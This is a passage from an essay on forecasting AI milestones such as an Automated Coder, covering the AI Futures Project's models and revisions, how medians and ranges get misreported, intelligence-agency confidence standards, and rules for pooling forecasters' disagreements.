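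Naam is right about the length of the horizon. OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks, which implies a 50% horizon of around three hours on real work, about a ninth of METR's figure. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, real work lags the benchmark by about a year. That is a serious correction, but it moves the forecast's dates later and doesn't undermine the forecast itself.

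A slower rate of growth would matter more, and Naam argues that the gap is widening. The horizon inside OpenAI at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend predicts. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could do at a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend implies that it nearly quadrupled, and OpenAI's figures are too coarse to show whether it did.

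METR has also tested models on work that is harder to score. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is a bigger problem for forecasts of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which needs good judgment about what to study, than for forecasts of the AC, because computers can check a lot of code automatically.

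Lifland and colleagues also tried using the leading AI company's revenue as a measure. Their model relates it to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or about a year of progress. Revenue has the advantage that customers pay for real work, not clean test problems. But it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers instead of research. The forecaster must again guess a threshold, this time the revenue of a company that has just built an AC. The group expected revenue growth to slow to between five and seven times a year. At six times a year, guessing a threshold ten times too high makes the forecast date 15 months too late.

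The August forecasts gave uplift the most weight because the level that corresponds to an AC is clearer and the trend seems closer to a plain exponential. That is reasonable for the AC, since uplift and the milestone both concern how much coding a company gets done. But the best data on uplift are the opinions of people who work for the companies concerned, so it makes sense to keep time horizon as a check.

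Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had guessed the inputs to all three. Someone who already expects an AC in late 2027 can easily choose thresholds that produce that date, without meaning to. To avoid this, the group tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting the uplift parameters.

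The methods agreed less when the group used a similar approach in November to date the SAR. Lifland and colleagues got mid-2028 by extrapolating what employees said about their own productivity, and late 2027 by extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. They also ran the full model and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up progress. The median date in those histories was February 2027. The same people produced all three dates in the same month, yet the dates span more than a year, and a reader can learn more from that spread than from an average.

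### From one date to a distribution

The three-parameter model gave May 2028 when each input was at its median. Suppose instead that the present uplift is equally likely to be 1.2x, 2x or 3x, and that the doubling time is equally likely to be 3.5, 5 or 10 months. These spreads are invented, but they have the same medians as Kokotajlo's estimates. With the AC still at 20x, there are nine equally likely dates:

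| Present uplift | Doubling time 3.5 months | 5 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | July 2027 | December 2027 | April 2029 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | March 2030 |
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | February 2032 |

The modal year is 2027, with three of the nine dates, more than any other year. The median is the fifth date in order, July 2028. The output at median parameters, in the middle of the table, is May 2028. All three describe the same forecast, but a careless reader could mistake them for three separate forecasts.

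As in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, the long late tail puts the median after the mode. The median also differs from the output at median parameters, because the dates are mostly late when one parameter favors an early date and the other a late one. Three of the dates are earlier than the middle of the table and five are later. A slow doubling time with a high present uplift puts the AC in 2029, and a fast doubling time with a low present uplift puts it two months later than the middle date.

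In this example the two numbers are two months apart, but in real models the gap is sometimes much larger. One of the November extrapolations gave July or September 2027 for the SAR, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty in the parameters.

A real simulation draws thousands of combinations instead of nine, and the forecaster has to decide whether the inputs are correlated. The table treats every pairing as equally likely. But if the evidence that exaggerates the present uplift also exaggerates its growth, optimistic errors in the two inputs tend to occur together, and so do pessimistic ones. The top left and bottom right corners of the table become more likely, and the range should be wider.

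The forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August, after adjusting the model's output by judgment, show why the range has to appear beside the median. These are the dates by which each of them gave the AC a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
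| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are within 26 months of one another, but the 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. The medians alone do not show that Lifland, the slowest of the three, still gave the AC a one in ten chance of arriving by June 2027 and the same chance of arriving after October 2070.

Forecasters should publish the median date, to the month, with the 10% and 90% dates. The modal year can help someone writing a scenario, who wants the most likely single story, but it should appear only beside the median. The output at median parameters, such as the May 2028 date above, helps explain a model because a reader can follow one run from start to finish, but it isn't a forecast, because nobody involved has to believe it.

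### The misreporting of January 2026

When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, it published several of these numbers but didn't make them easy to tell apart. *The Guardian* covered the change under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and *The Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and *The Washington Post* also reported it.

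Most of this coverage started from 2027, the year in the scenario's title and its authors' modal year. According to the correction that the AI Futures Project published in January, *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* took the new date from the model's output at median parameters. *The Washington Post* also used medians that Kokotajlo had posted on Twitter. Neither the model's output nor the posted medians are comparable with a modal year.

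The new date came from Lifland's median parameters, which the model's website used by default, but the same four newspapers implied that it represented Kokotajlo's view. In January 2026 Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) was January 2035, and Kokotajlo's was December 2030. Lifland also thought that the model's date for TED-AI was about a year and a half too late. A reader could therefore have concluded that Kokotajlo expected TED-AI several years later than he did.

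The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but the change of statistic added about a year to the apparent delay. The group had no record of which month in 2028 his original median fell in, so its forecast history uses mid-2028. On that basis, his median moved by nearly two and a half years, rather than the nearly three and a half obtained by counting from mid-2027.

*The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* also implied that the authors had been confident that an AI milestone would arrive in 2027. The authors had not been confident, and had said so several times in the scenario. But they had put the year they thought most likely in the title, and far more people see a title than read a passage about uncertainty.

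The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It had not reported its old medians or its new modal year very prominently, so a journalist who wanted to compare two medians or two modes would have had to search for the missing number. The note that the website's default dates used Lifland's parameters appeared only in the introductory text at the top left, where a hurried reader could miss it.

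The group switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. It also published a table that gives the modal year, the median and the date at median parameters for each milestone. The table lists the forecasters' own views and the models' outputs in separate rows. Alongside it, the group published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, which in some cases goes back to 2018.

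The table was the most valuable of these changes, and it should have come out with the model in December. Journalists covering a new forecast nearly always ask how it differs from the old one. If the forecaster doesn't print the old figure next to the new one, for the same person, milestone and statistic, journalists will find an old figure themselves, probably the most famous one because it is the easiest to find.

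### How the wording of the question moves the answer

A forecaster can give a probability for a fixed date ("a 30% chance by 2040") or a date for a fixed probability ("a 50% chance by 2070"). Both describe points on the same cumulative curve, but readers can't convert a single point of one kind into the other without guessing the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project faced this problem when reconstructing Kokotajlo's early views. In 2018 he had given a 30% chance of AI matching human intelligence by 2040, which the group thought might mean a median of about 2070. By early 2020 he had raised a similar figure to 40%, which the group took to mean a median of about 2050. It therefore translated a rise of ten percentage points into a median about 20 years earlier, and much of that shift depends on the curve it assumed.

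Survey respondents would also give inconsistent answers to the two questions. Asking "what is the chance by year X?" generally produces later forecasts than asking "by what year is there an X% chance?" AI Impacts found this in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Respondents asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median answer of 40 years away. Those asked for the chance of it within 40 years gave a median answer of only 30%.

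According to Sarma and colleagues, the framing of a question can shift survey estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. The estimated date for high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Framing doesn't explain that move, because both surveys used the same mixture of wordings. But two surveys that each used a different single wording could differ by about as much even if opinion had not changed.

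Neither wording is known to give more accurate answers, so a survey should randomly assign respondents to the two versions, as this series does, and publish the results both separately and combined. If the two medians were 2040 and 2053, for example, publishing only a single date in between would hide a 13-year difference caused by the wording.

An individual forecaster can do better by estimating both the date for a given probability and the probability by a given date, then comparing the answers. Someone who gives a median of 2030 and then, asked separately, gives a 35% chance by the end of 2030 has contradicted themselves and needs to decide which number they believe. Once the answers agree, the forecaster should publish the dates for 10%, 50% and 90%, along with the probabilities for a few fixed dates, such as the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Those dates should stay the same from one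 forecast to the next. Readers can then see how a probability has changed without reconstructing a curve, and whoever grades the forecast at the end of 2027 will have a number to check.

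## Stating confidence separately from probability

Two forecasters can both give a 50% chance for very different reasons. Suppose one has followed an AI benchmark for seven years, forecasting its next score every quarter, and the score has come in above the forecast median about half the time. This forecaster gives a 50% chance that the score will pass a certain level by the end of 2027, because the trend crosses that level at about that date. The other gives a 50% chance that a secretive lab will have an Automated Coder (AC) by then, but knows almost nothing about the lab and chose 50% because they had no reason to lean either way.

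Anyone who had to bet on both forecasts today should accept the same odds. But a single leaked memo could move the forecast about the lab to 10% or 90%, while another quarter's benchmark score would probably move the capability forecast by only a few points. Someone who can delay a decision for three months therefore has much more to gain by waiting if the decision depends on what the lab does.

A forecast needs a statement of analytic confidence, meaning how sound the basis of the judgment is, because the percentage alone doesn't show this. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) gives an example from Syria. In 2012 an analyst might have given even odds that President Bashar al-Assad would fall, either after weighing a large body of good but conflicting evidence or after seeing very little evidence. In the second case, the analyst should warn readers that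 new evidence could change the odds dramatically.

Analytic confidence is easy to confuse with overconfidence, the tendency to assign too much certainty to one's judgments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that political psychologists often claim national security officials are overconfident, while other scholars think officials are too timid. A forecaster whose 95% forecasts come true only 70% of the time is overconfident, even if they admitted each time that the evidence was thin.

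### The American rule

US intelligence agencies follow a written rule on this, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) and has amended it slightly since. When analysts express a likelihood, they must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
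|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

If analysts also give a confidence level, such as "high confidence", they must not put it in the same sentence as the likelihood. An AI forecaster following this rule could write: "An AC will probably exist by January 2030. We have low confidence in this judgment because the best data come from the staff of the companies concerned."

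The directive also requires analysts to explain what makes them uncertain, such as old information, gaps in what they know or the nature of the question, and to show how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would make them more or less uncertain. For a forecast of an AC, one indicator would be an outside measurement of how much AI speeds up a company's engineers.

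AI forecasters should adopt these duties but not the directive's probability words. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029. Under the directive, that is "unlikely", and it would still be if he raised the figure to 44%. The words are even less useful for small risks. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a phrase meaning "less than five percent" could cover one in a hundred or one in a million, a difference that matters a great deal when assessing the risk that a terrorist group captures a nuclear weapon.

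### Kent's words and the 1976 trial

The table descends from "Words of Estimative Probability", an essay that Sherman Kent, often called the father of intelligence analysis, published in 1964. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, reproduces Kent's scale:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
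- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Kent's ranges left gaps, so an analyst who thought an event had a 15% chance had no phrase for it. The 2015 table closes the gaps. Kent also left out confidence, according to an internal review that ODNI (2024) released under the Freedom of Information Act.

In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried giving each judgment in some of its reports a percentage for its probability and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material: A for high, B for medium and C for low. Senior officials at the Pentagon had complained about phrases like "it is believed", and General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, thought analysts should be able to use numbers if weather forecasters could.

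The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but respondents showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all major judgments in one of its main series of reports. It continued doing so until at least August 1977, and probably for another two years or so.

Marchio has found no definitive account of why the practice ended. The officials who had pushed for it left, and some analysts worried that a percentage made a hunch look more precise than it was. A DIA analyst from the period blamed a lack of training and the agency's failure to consistently track whether its judgments came true. Without such a record, nobody could tell whether events that analysts called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

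The survey is weak evidence against stating confidence. Only 17% of the readers replied, and the letters graded just the sources, so a reader who saw a "C" could tell that the sources were poor but not whether to wait for better ones.

### What the agencies meant by "moderate confidence"

Confidence levels became common only after 2000, and at first US intelligence agencies didn't define them. The October 2002 estimate, which wrongly concluded that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, used them without explanation. In 2004 Congress required intelligence reports to express uncertainty or confidence properly. The 2007 version of the directive told analysts to state their level of confidence but didn't define the levels, according to the review that ODNI released, which covers information up to April 2019.

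Most agencies rated confidence as high, moderate or low, but they disagreed about the criteria for each level. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. Two agencies could therefore report different levels of confidence even if they had the same evidence and agreed about what it showed. Many analysts seem to have defaulted to "moderate".

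Analysts also used "confidence" to mean probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 examples in the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. The rule about separate sentences was meant to stop this. It came from guidance that a senior official issued in 2013 after readers complained, and it entered the directive in 2015. The review found that confusion continued afterwards, which is unsurprising because the rule moved the term into its own sentence without defining it.

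The review sets out four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing. It gives a nonsensical example in which an analyst judges that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow but has low confidence in that judgment.

Whether a high probability can sensibly be paired with low confidence depends on the missing definition of confidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Hayden recalls being sure that it was part of a weapons programme but reporting this with low confidence, because the agency could not find the programme's other parts. This makes sense if confidence measures how much direct evidence an analyst has, since Hayden was relying on general knowledge of why a state would build such a reactor. Similarly, a doctor can be nearly certain that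 a patient doesn't have a very rare disease before running any tests.

### Splitting confidence into three

In a later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" combines three separate things: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of opinion that a reasonable person could hold, and how much a judgment is likely to change in response to new information. Reliability here means how far a judgment rests on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior beliefs.

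The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows why it helps to state confidence separately from probability. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, whereas his own experience with the failed Iraq estimate had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama learned something about the range of reasonable opinion that he could not have learned from an average of 78%.

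Obama asked for more information in autumn 2010 and ordered the raid in spring 2011. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the difference was that by spring the agency had run out of practical ways to find out who lived in the compound. Every week of delay also gave the occupants another chance to leave. In Syria, Bush's analysts were more certain and had better evidence, but the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so the United States could keep watching it and lose little by waiting. Bush decided not to strike.

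One new result changes a forecast based on many cases less than a forecast based on few. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance because 50 of 100 similar cases turned out "yes". One more "yes" raises the estimate to 51 out of 101, or about 50.5%. If the forecaster had seen only two cases, one of each kind, another "yes" would raise it to two out of three, or about 67%. An AI milestone arrives only once, so nobody can count cases this way, but a forecaster can still ask how much one surprising result would change the estimate.

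Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people can use the three kinds of confidence. They gave 223 officials at the National War College descriptions of a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each description included a probability and one sentence covering all three kinds of confidence, and the researchers varied each of these at random. All three kinds of confidence affected how the officials judged the decisions. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online, with no special training, could consistently tell the three apart when making political forecasts.

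These experiments show that people understand the distinctions, but not that analysts can estimate each kind of confidence accurately. The researchers knew of no real case in which officials had discussed all three kinds together.

Stating confidence separately still solves much of the problem, mainly because it includes how far a judgment might move. An agency can't easily check whether "moderate confidence" was right, but if an analyst writes that a 60% estimate is unlikely to leave the range from 50% to 70% within a year, anyone can check a year later. The statement needs a time limit, because almost any judgment will move eventually. It also needs an assumption about how much effort will go into finding out more.

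Saying how far an estimate might move is not enough to convey confidence in it. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of estimating the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030. The estimate would be largely speculative, yet further study might barely change it, because there is little more to learn in time. A reader told only that the estimate was stable could mistake it for a well-founded one. A forecaster should therefore also describe the evidence, and can show the range of reasonable opinion by printing other forecasters' numbers.

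### Why forecasters adjust their models

When AI forecasters use a model, its range of dates covers only the uncertainty that its builders put into it, not the chance that they left something out or made a mistake in the code. Forecasters therefore often also publish an all-things-considered forecast, which is their final view after allowing for such omissions and mistakes.

Alongside *AI 2027*, Lifland published a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, a milestone similar to an AC but somewhat stronger. With Lifland's own inputs, the group's more detailed model gave December 2028, and its simpler one, which extended the trend in time horizons, gave August 2027. Lifland chose a later date than either because he expected most of what the models left out to slow progress. By August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 looked closer to the truth than December 2028.

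A forecaster who trusts a model less should widen the range at both ends, which makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. To move the median, the forecaster needs a reason to think that the model errs in one direction. Lifland gave one in August 2026, guessing that training data would hold progress back a little, whereas the new model assumed that the supply of data would keep pace with better algorithms. Apart from that, Lifland made a smaller allowance for unknown problems than in 2025, because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly.

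Brendan Halstead's adjustment in the same update is easier to follow because it is stated in probabilities. The model's output was a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Halstead didn't publish a calculation, but one way to reach these figures is to suppose that the model has an 80% chance of being roughly right, and that if it is wrong, the chance of an AC is only 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. The combined chance by 2030 is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%, and the same calculation for 2035 gives about 80%.

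Doubts about a model should therefore change the probability first. If a forecaster published the model's 70% with a note of "low confidence", readers would have to lower the figure themselves, and most would not know by how much.

Kokotajlo adjusted the model's date for an AC by only a month and became slightly more confident because his three methods agreed. The whole group reported feeling "somewhat more confident" in August, three months before it moved its dates sharply earlier. The group hadn't indicated how large a move would be surprising, so nobody could use the November revision to test that claim. The revision alone doesn't prove the claim wrong, since strong new evidence can move even a well-founded forecast.

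Adjustments to a model's output, like the choice of thresholds, can bring a forecaster back to the date they already believed. Forecasters should therefore report the model's output next to their final forecast and explain the difference.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the models behind *AI 2027*, arguing that they had little support from data or theory and that people should not base life decisions on them. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published a full reply in December, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

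| titotal's criticism | The group's reply |
|---|---|
| Run backwards, the model gives implausible figures for the past | Conceded, and mostly due to a bug |
| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | Conceded, but less important than titotal thought |
| The detailed model joined its parts badly | Conceded |
| Many different curves fit the same data | Agreed |
| The case for faster-than-exponential growth was weak | Conceded that the published case was underdeveloped, but not that the growth was unlikely |
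| The model was too complicated for so little data | Rejected, because the group would otherwise have to adjust for the missing factors by intuition |
| People should not base life decisions on such a model | Rejected, because the alternative is to rely on intuition alone |

The bug concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. The model started with a speedup of 1.1x and ended with 8.5x when the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had meant the speedup minus 1 to grow by a steady percentage, as in the later uplift model, but the code made the whole speedup grow that way. Halfway through, it gave 3.06x instead of the intended 1.87x, so AI sped up research too much too early. When run backwards, the code gave past speedups below 1x, which would mean AI had once slowed researchers down. Fixing this bug alone made the simpler model's median nine months later.

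The disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth was more fundamental. The simpler model gave a 45% chance of such a trend, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. titotal pointed out that those 45 months don't depend on the starting horizon. An AI limited to tasks that take humans 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks.

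The group replied that an AI with a much shorter horizon would also have a longer doubling time, so nobody should change one number without the other. That answers the nanosecond example but doesn't show that 10% is the right figure, and the date depends heavily on it. Lifland's estimates of how much easier successive doublings should get implied about 7% at short horizons and 30% at long ones. Applied to the whole path, 7% would put the infinite horizon 64 months away and 30% would put it 15 months away. Lifland did not consider these estimates strong evidence, but there was little other evidence to use.

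The group first replied in June that the critique was not strong enough to move its overall median significantly. By December it had dealt with the points that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, raised, and had made a few small fixes of its own. With Lifland's inputs, the simpler model's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The corrected date was close to the 2030 forecast that Lifland had published all along, so the allowance for unknown problems was about the right size in this case.

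titotal was right about the model's weaknesses but drew too strong a conclusion from them. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a response on the forum LessWrong, praises the technical analysis but finds titotal much too sure of the philosophical conclusions. Someone deciding whether to start law school has to make some assumption about how soon AI might replace lawyers, and refusing to name a probability usually means acting as if it were close to zero. A rough 30% is more useful than that, provided that readers know it is rough.

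The original forecast didn't make this clear enough. The group has since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment and is highly uncertain. This is true, but like "low confidence", it doesn't show whether a 55% chance might become 50% or 30%.

### A form for AI forecasts

A forecaster can avoid this by publishing a probability, the basis for it, and how far it could plausibly move within a year and on what evidence. Halstead's August forecast could have looked like this. The probability and its basis are real, but the figures for how it might move are invented:

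- There is a 60% chance that an AC will exist by January 2030, if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.
- The estimate comes from a model that relies mainly on coding uplift, for which the best data are the opinions of AI companies' staff. The model gave 70%, and the forecaster lowered it to allow for what the model leaves out.
- By August 2027 the estimate could rise to 80% if an outside evaluator finds that coding uplift at a leading company has passed 6x. Otherwise it will probably fall to about 50%. The forecaster gives a one in three chance that the evaluator will find this.

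The last item has to agree with the first, because the possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they are, must average to today's estimate. Here, a one-third chance of moving to 80% and a two-thirds chance of moving to 50% average to 60%. A forecaster who gives 60% but expects the figure to rise on average should raise it now. By the same rule, if seeing a piece of evidence would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower the probability. Forecasters easily forget this when nothing dramatic happens for a year.

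The basis given for a forecast should be specific enough for a reader to disagree with. "Expert judgment and trend data" is too vague because it would fit almost any AI forecast. If the stated basis is staff opinions, a reader who thinks that staff exaggerate can give the forecast less weight.

Forecasters can't list every piece of evidence that might change their forecasts. The 25-point fall in the 2025 model came from corrections to the model, which no list of future benchmark results would have included. A forecast from a new model therefore needs a wider range for how far the probability might move than one from a model that outsiders have already checked for errors. Forecasters who have published for several years can use the size of their past revisions to estimate how much wider that range should be.

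## Recording disagreement between forecasters

Suppose three people each give a 50% chance that an Automated Coder (AC) will exist by 2030, and another three give 5%, 50% and 95%. Both groups have a mean and a median of 50%, so reporting only one of those figures would hide the second group's disagreement. The people who said 5% and 95% can't both have read the evidence well, and a reader could learn a lot from finding out where they differ.

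A group can publish each member's distribution by name, or give a pooled number with the spread around it. It can also settle on one main judgment and print a dissent beside it, with the dissenter's name and reasons.

The AI Futures Project publishes its members' forecast distributions under their names, which some readers dislike. In the comments on the August 2026 update, one reader said it was odd to see the members' forecasts diverge, and that if they couldn't persuade each other, the reader wouldn't change their own view much either. Another replied that different answers from people with similar information were interesting in themselves. The first reader was right that the disagreement is a reason for doubt, but merging the forecasts would only have hidden it.

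### Pooling 1%, 10% and 50%

Suppose three forecasters give an event a 1%, 10% and 50% chance. The mean is about 20% and the median is 10%. A third way to combine the forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. The product of these odds is 1/891. Its cube root gives odds of about 1 to 9.6, which is a probability of about 9%.

The rules respond very differently when one forecaster becomes more extreme:

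| Rule | 1%, 10%, 50% | 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 1%, 10%, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9% | 2% | 18% |

The mean suits a reader who thinks one of the three forecasters understands the problem but has no idea which. Giving each forecaster a one-third chance of being right produces the mean, 20%. The mean hardly changes if the most sceptical forecaster says 0.01% instead of 1%, which is a strength if people choose very small numbers carelessly and a weakness if they choose them with care.

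The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when the forecasters reason similarly but make independent mistakes in weighing the evidence. It also gives the same result whether the forecasters update on new evidence before or after combining their forecasts. Suppose all three learn something that multiplies their odds by four. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 38% if they update first and 51% if they combine first, while the geometric mean of odds gives 29% either way. Its drawback is that a single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%.

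The median protects against typing errors and joke forecasts, so it is a good default for a large online crowd. With only three people, it is just the middle person's forecast.

Research supports combining forecasts more clearly than it supports any one way of combining them. Robert Clemen's 1989 review, *Combining Forecasts*, found that combining usually improves accuracy and that simple averages often do as well as elaborate methods. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used data from more than 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical questions. Its best rule took the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and then moved the result further from 50%. This adjustment makes sense if forecasters hold different evidence, because the group then has more evidence than any one member. AI forecasters mostly read the same METR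 reports and company surveys, so the case for adjusting their average this way is much weaker.

For AI timelines the mean is usually the better choice, because forecasters disagree mostly about which picture of AI progress is correct. Grace and colleagues in effect used the mean when they averaged their respondents' curves. But in the example above, one rule gives more than double the answer of the other, so anyone who publishes a pooled number should name the rule.

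There is a good case for publishing the mean forecast. If the event in the example doesn't happen, the three forecasters' squared errors average 0.087, while the squared error of their mean forecast is 0.041. If it does happen, the figures are 0.680 and 0.635. The mean forecast has a lower squared error than the forecasters' average in both cases, as it does for any set of forecasts that differ. It won't beat the best forecaster, but nobody knows in advance who that is.

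A single number also helps people who have to act on a forecast. A minister can set only one budget for a programme, and a minister given three dates can pick whichever suits a decision already made. A group should therefore usually give a pooled number alongside the individual forecasts.

### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

American intelligence agencies have long printed dissents. A National Intelligence Estimate gives the agencies' joint judgment on a question, and an agency that disagrees can add its view under its own name.

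The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes stated, with moderate confidence, that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire related capabilities, but it did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq had an integrated programme to build a bomb. It therefore refused to project "a timeline for the completion of activities it does not now see happening".

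INR also disputed particular pieces of evidence. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought they were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy considered the tubes poorly suited to this. INR agreed, and thought Iraq probably wanted them for artillery rockets. The Department of Energy still joined the majority in concluding that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. A vote for or against the estimate would not have recorded that the two agencies agreed about the tubes but disagreed about the programme.

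The estimate was more than 90 pages long. Its opening summary stated the main nuclear judgment and referred readers to a box at the end of the summary, where INR set out its view. INR's objection to another claim, that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, was much harder to find. INR called the claim "highly dubious" in an annex, in a passage about the tubes, some 60 pages after the main discussion of uranium. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in 2004 that the objection had ended up there by accident, partly because the agencies had written the estimate in a hurry.

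Many readers missed the dissent or never had the chance to see it. The unclassified version the CIA released that October said "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. It didn't name INR or mention its wider doubt about the nuclear programme. President George W. Bush used the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that, according to White House officials, neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole estimate, including the passage that called the claim dubious.

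After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and they found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. INR had been right to doubt that the programme had resumed, but it had not dissented from the estimate's judgments that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which were also wrong. The case is a reason to make dissents easy to find without assuming they are correct.

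A dissent should appear beside the number it disputes, including in every shorter version of the forecast. This need not take much space. Anyone reporting the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 could add that Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%. He warns that past observations are noisy and that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot. The report could also mention that he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028 even without a slowdown. Readers could then see that Mowshowitz disagrees about the odds for 2027, not about whether the danger is close.

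### Three forecasters using one model

The AI Futures Project's members use the same model and forecast the same milestones, but each of them chooses their own parameters, adjusts the output by judgment and publishes the resulting distribution. The April update from the AI Futures Project and the August update from Lifland and colleagues show how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the AC moved:

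| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Over eight months, both forecasters moved their medians about two years earlier, but the gap between them stayed at roughly two years. Both had concluded from new evidence that progress was faster, but the evidence had not resolved their disagreement. The gap grew relative to the time remaining, with Lifland's expected wait going from about one and a half times Kokotajlo's in December to almost three times in August.

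When a reader pointed this out, Lifland replied that the ratio was a poor measure, because medians of one day and ten days from now would call for much the same action. The plain difference isn't ideal either, because a one-year gap matters more when the date is close than when it is a decade away. Lifland still found it somewhat concerning that the gap had not closed.

A reader of the April update asked which disagreements explained the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts and how large each one was. The published parameters give part of the answer. In April, Kokotajlo thought AI's time horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5. Over ten doublings, this difference accounts for only 5 months of the roughly 24-month gap.

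In August the growth rate of coding uplift became more important. Lifland thought uplift was taking longer to double than the 5 months Kokotajlo used. With Kokotajlo's other inputs in the simple uplift model, each extra month of doubling time delays the AC by a little over 4 months. The doubling time would have to be about 11 months to explain the whole 26-month gap between their medians.

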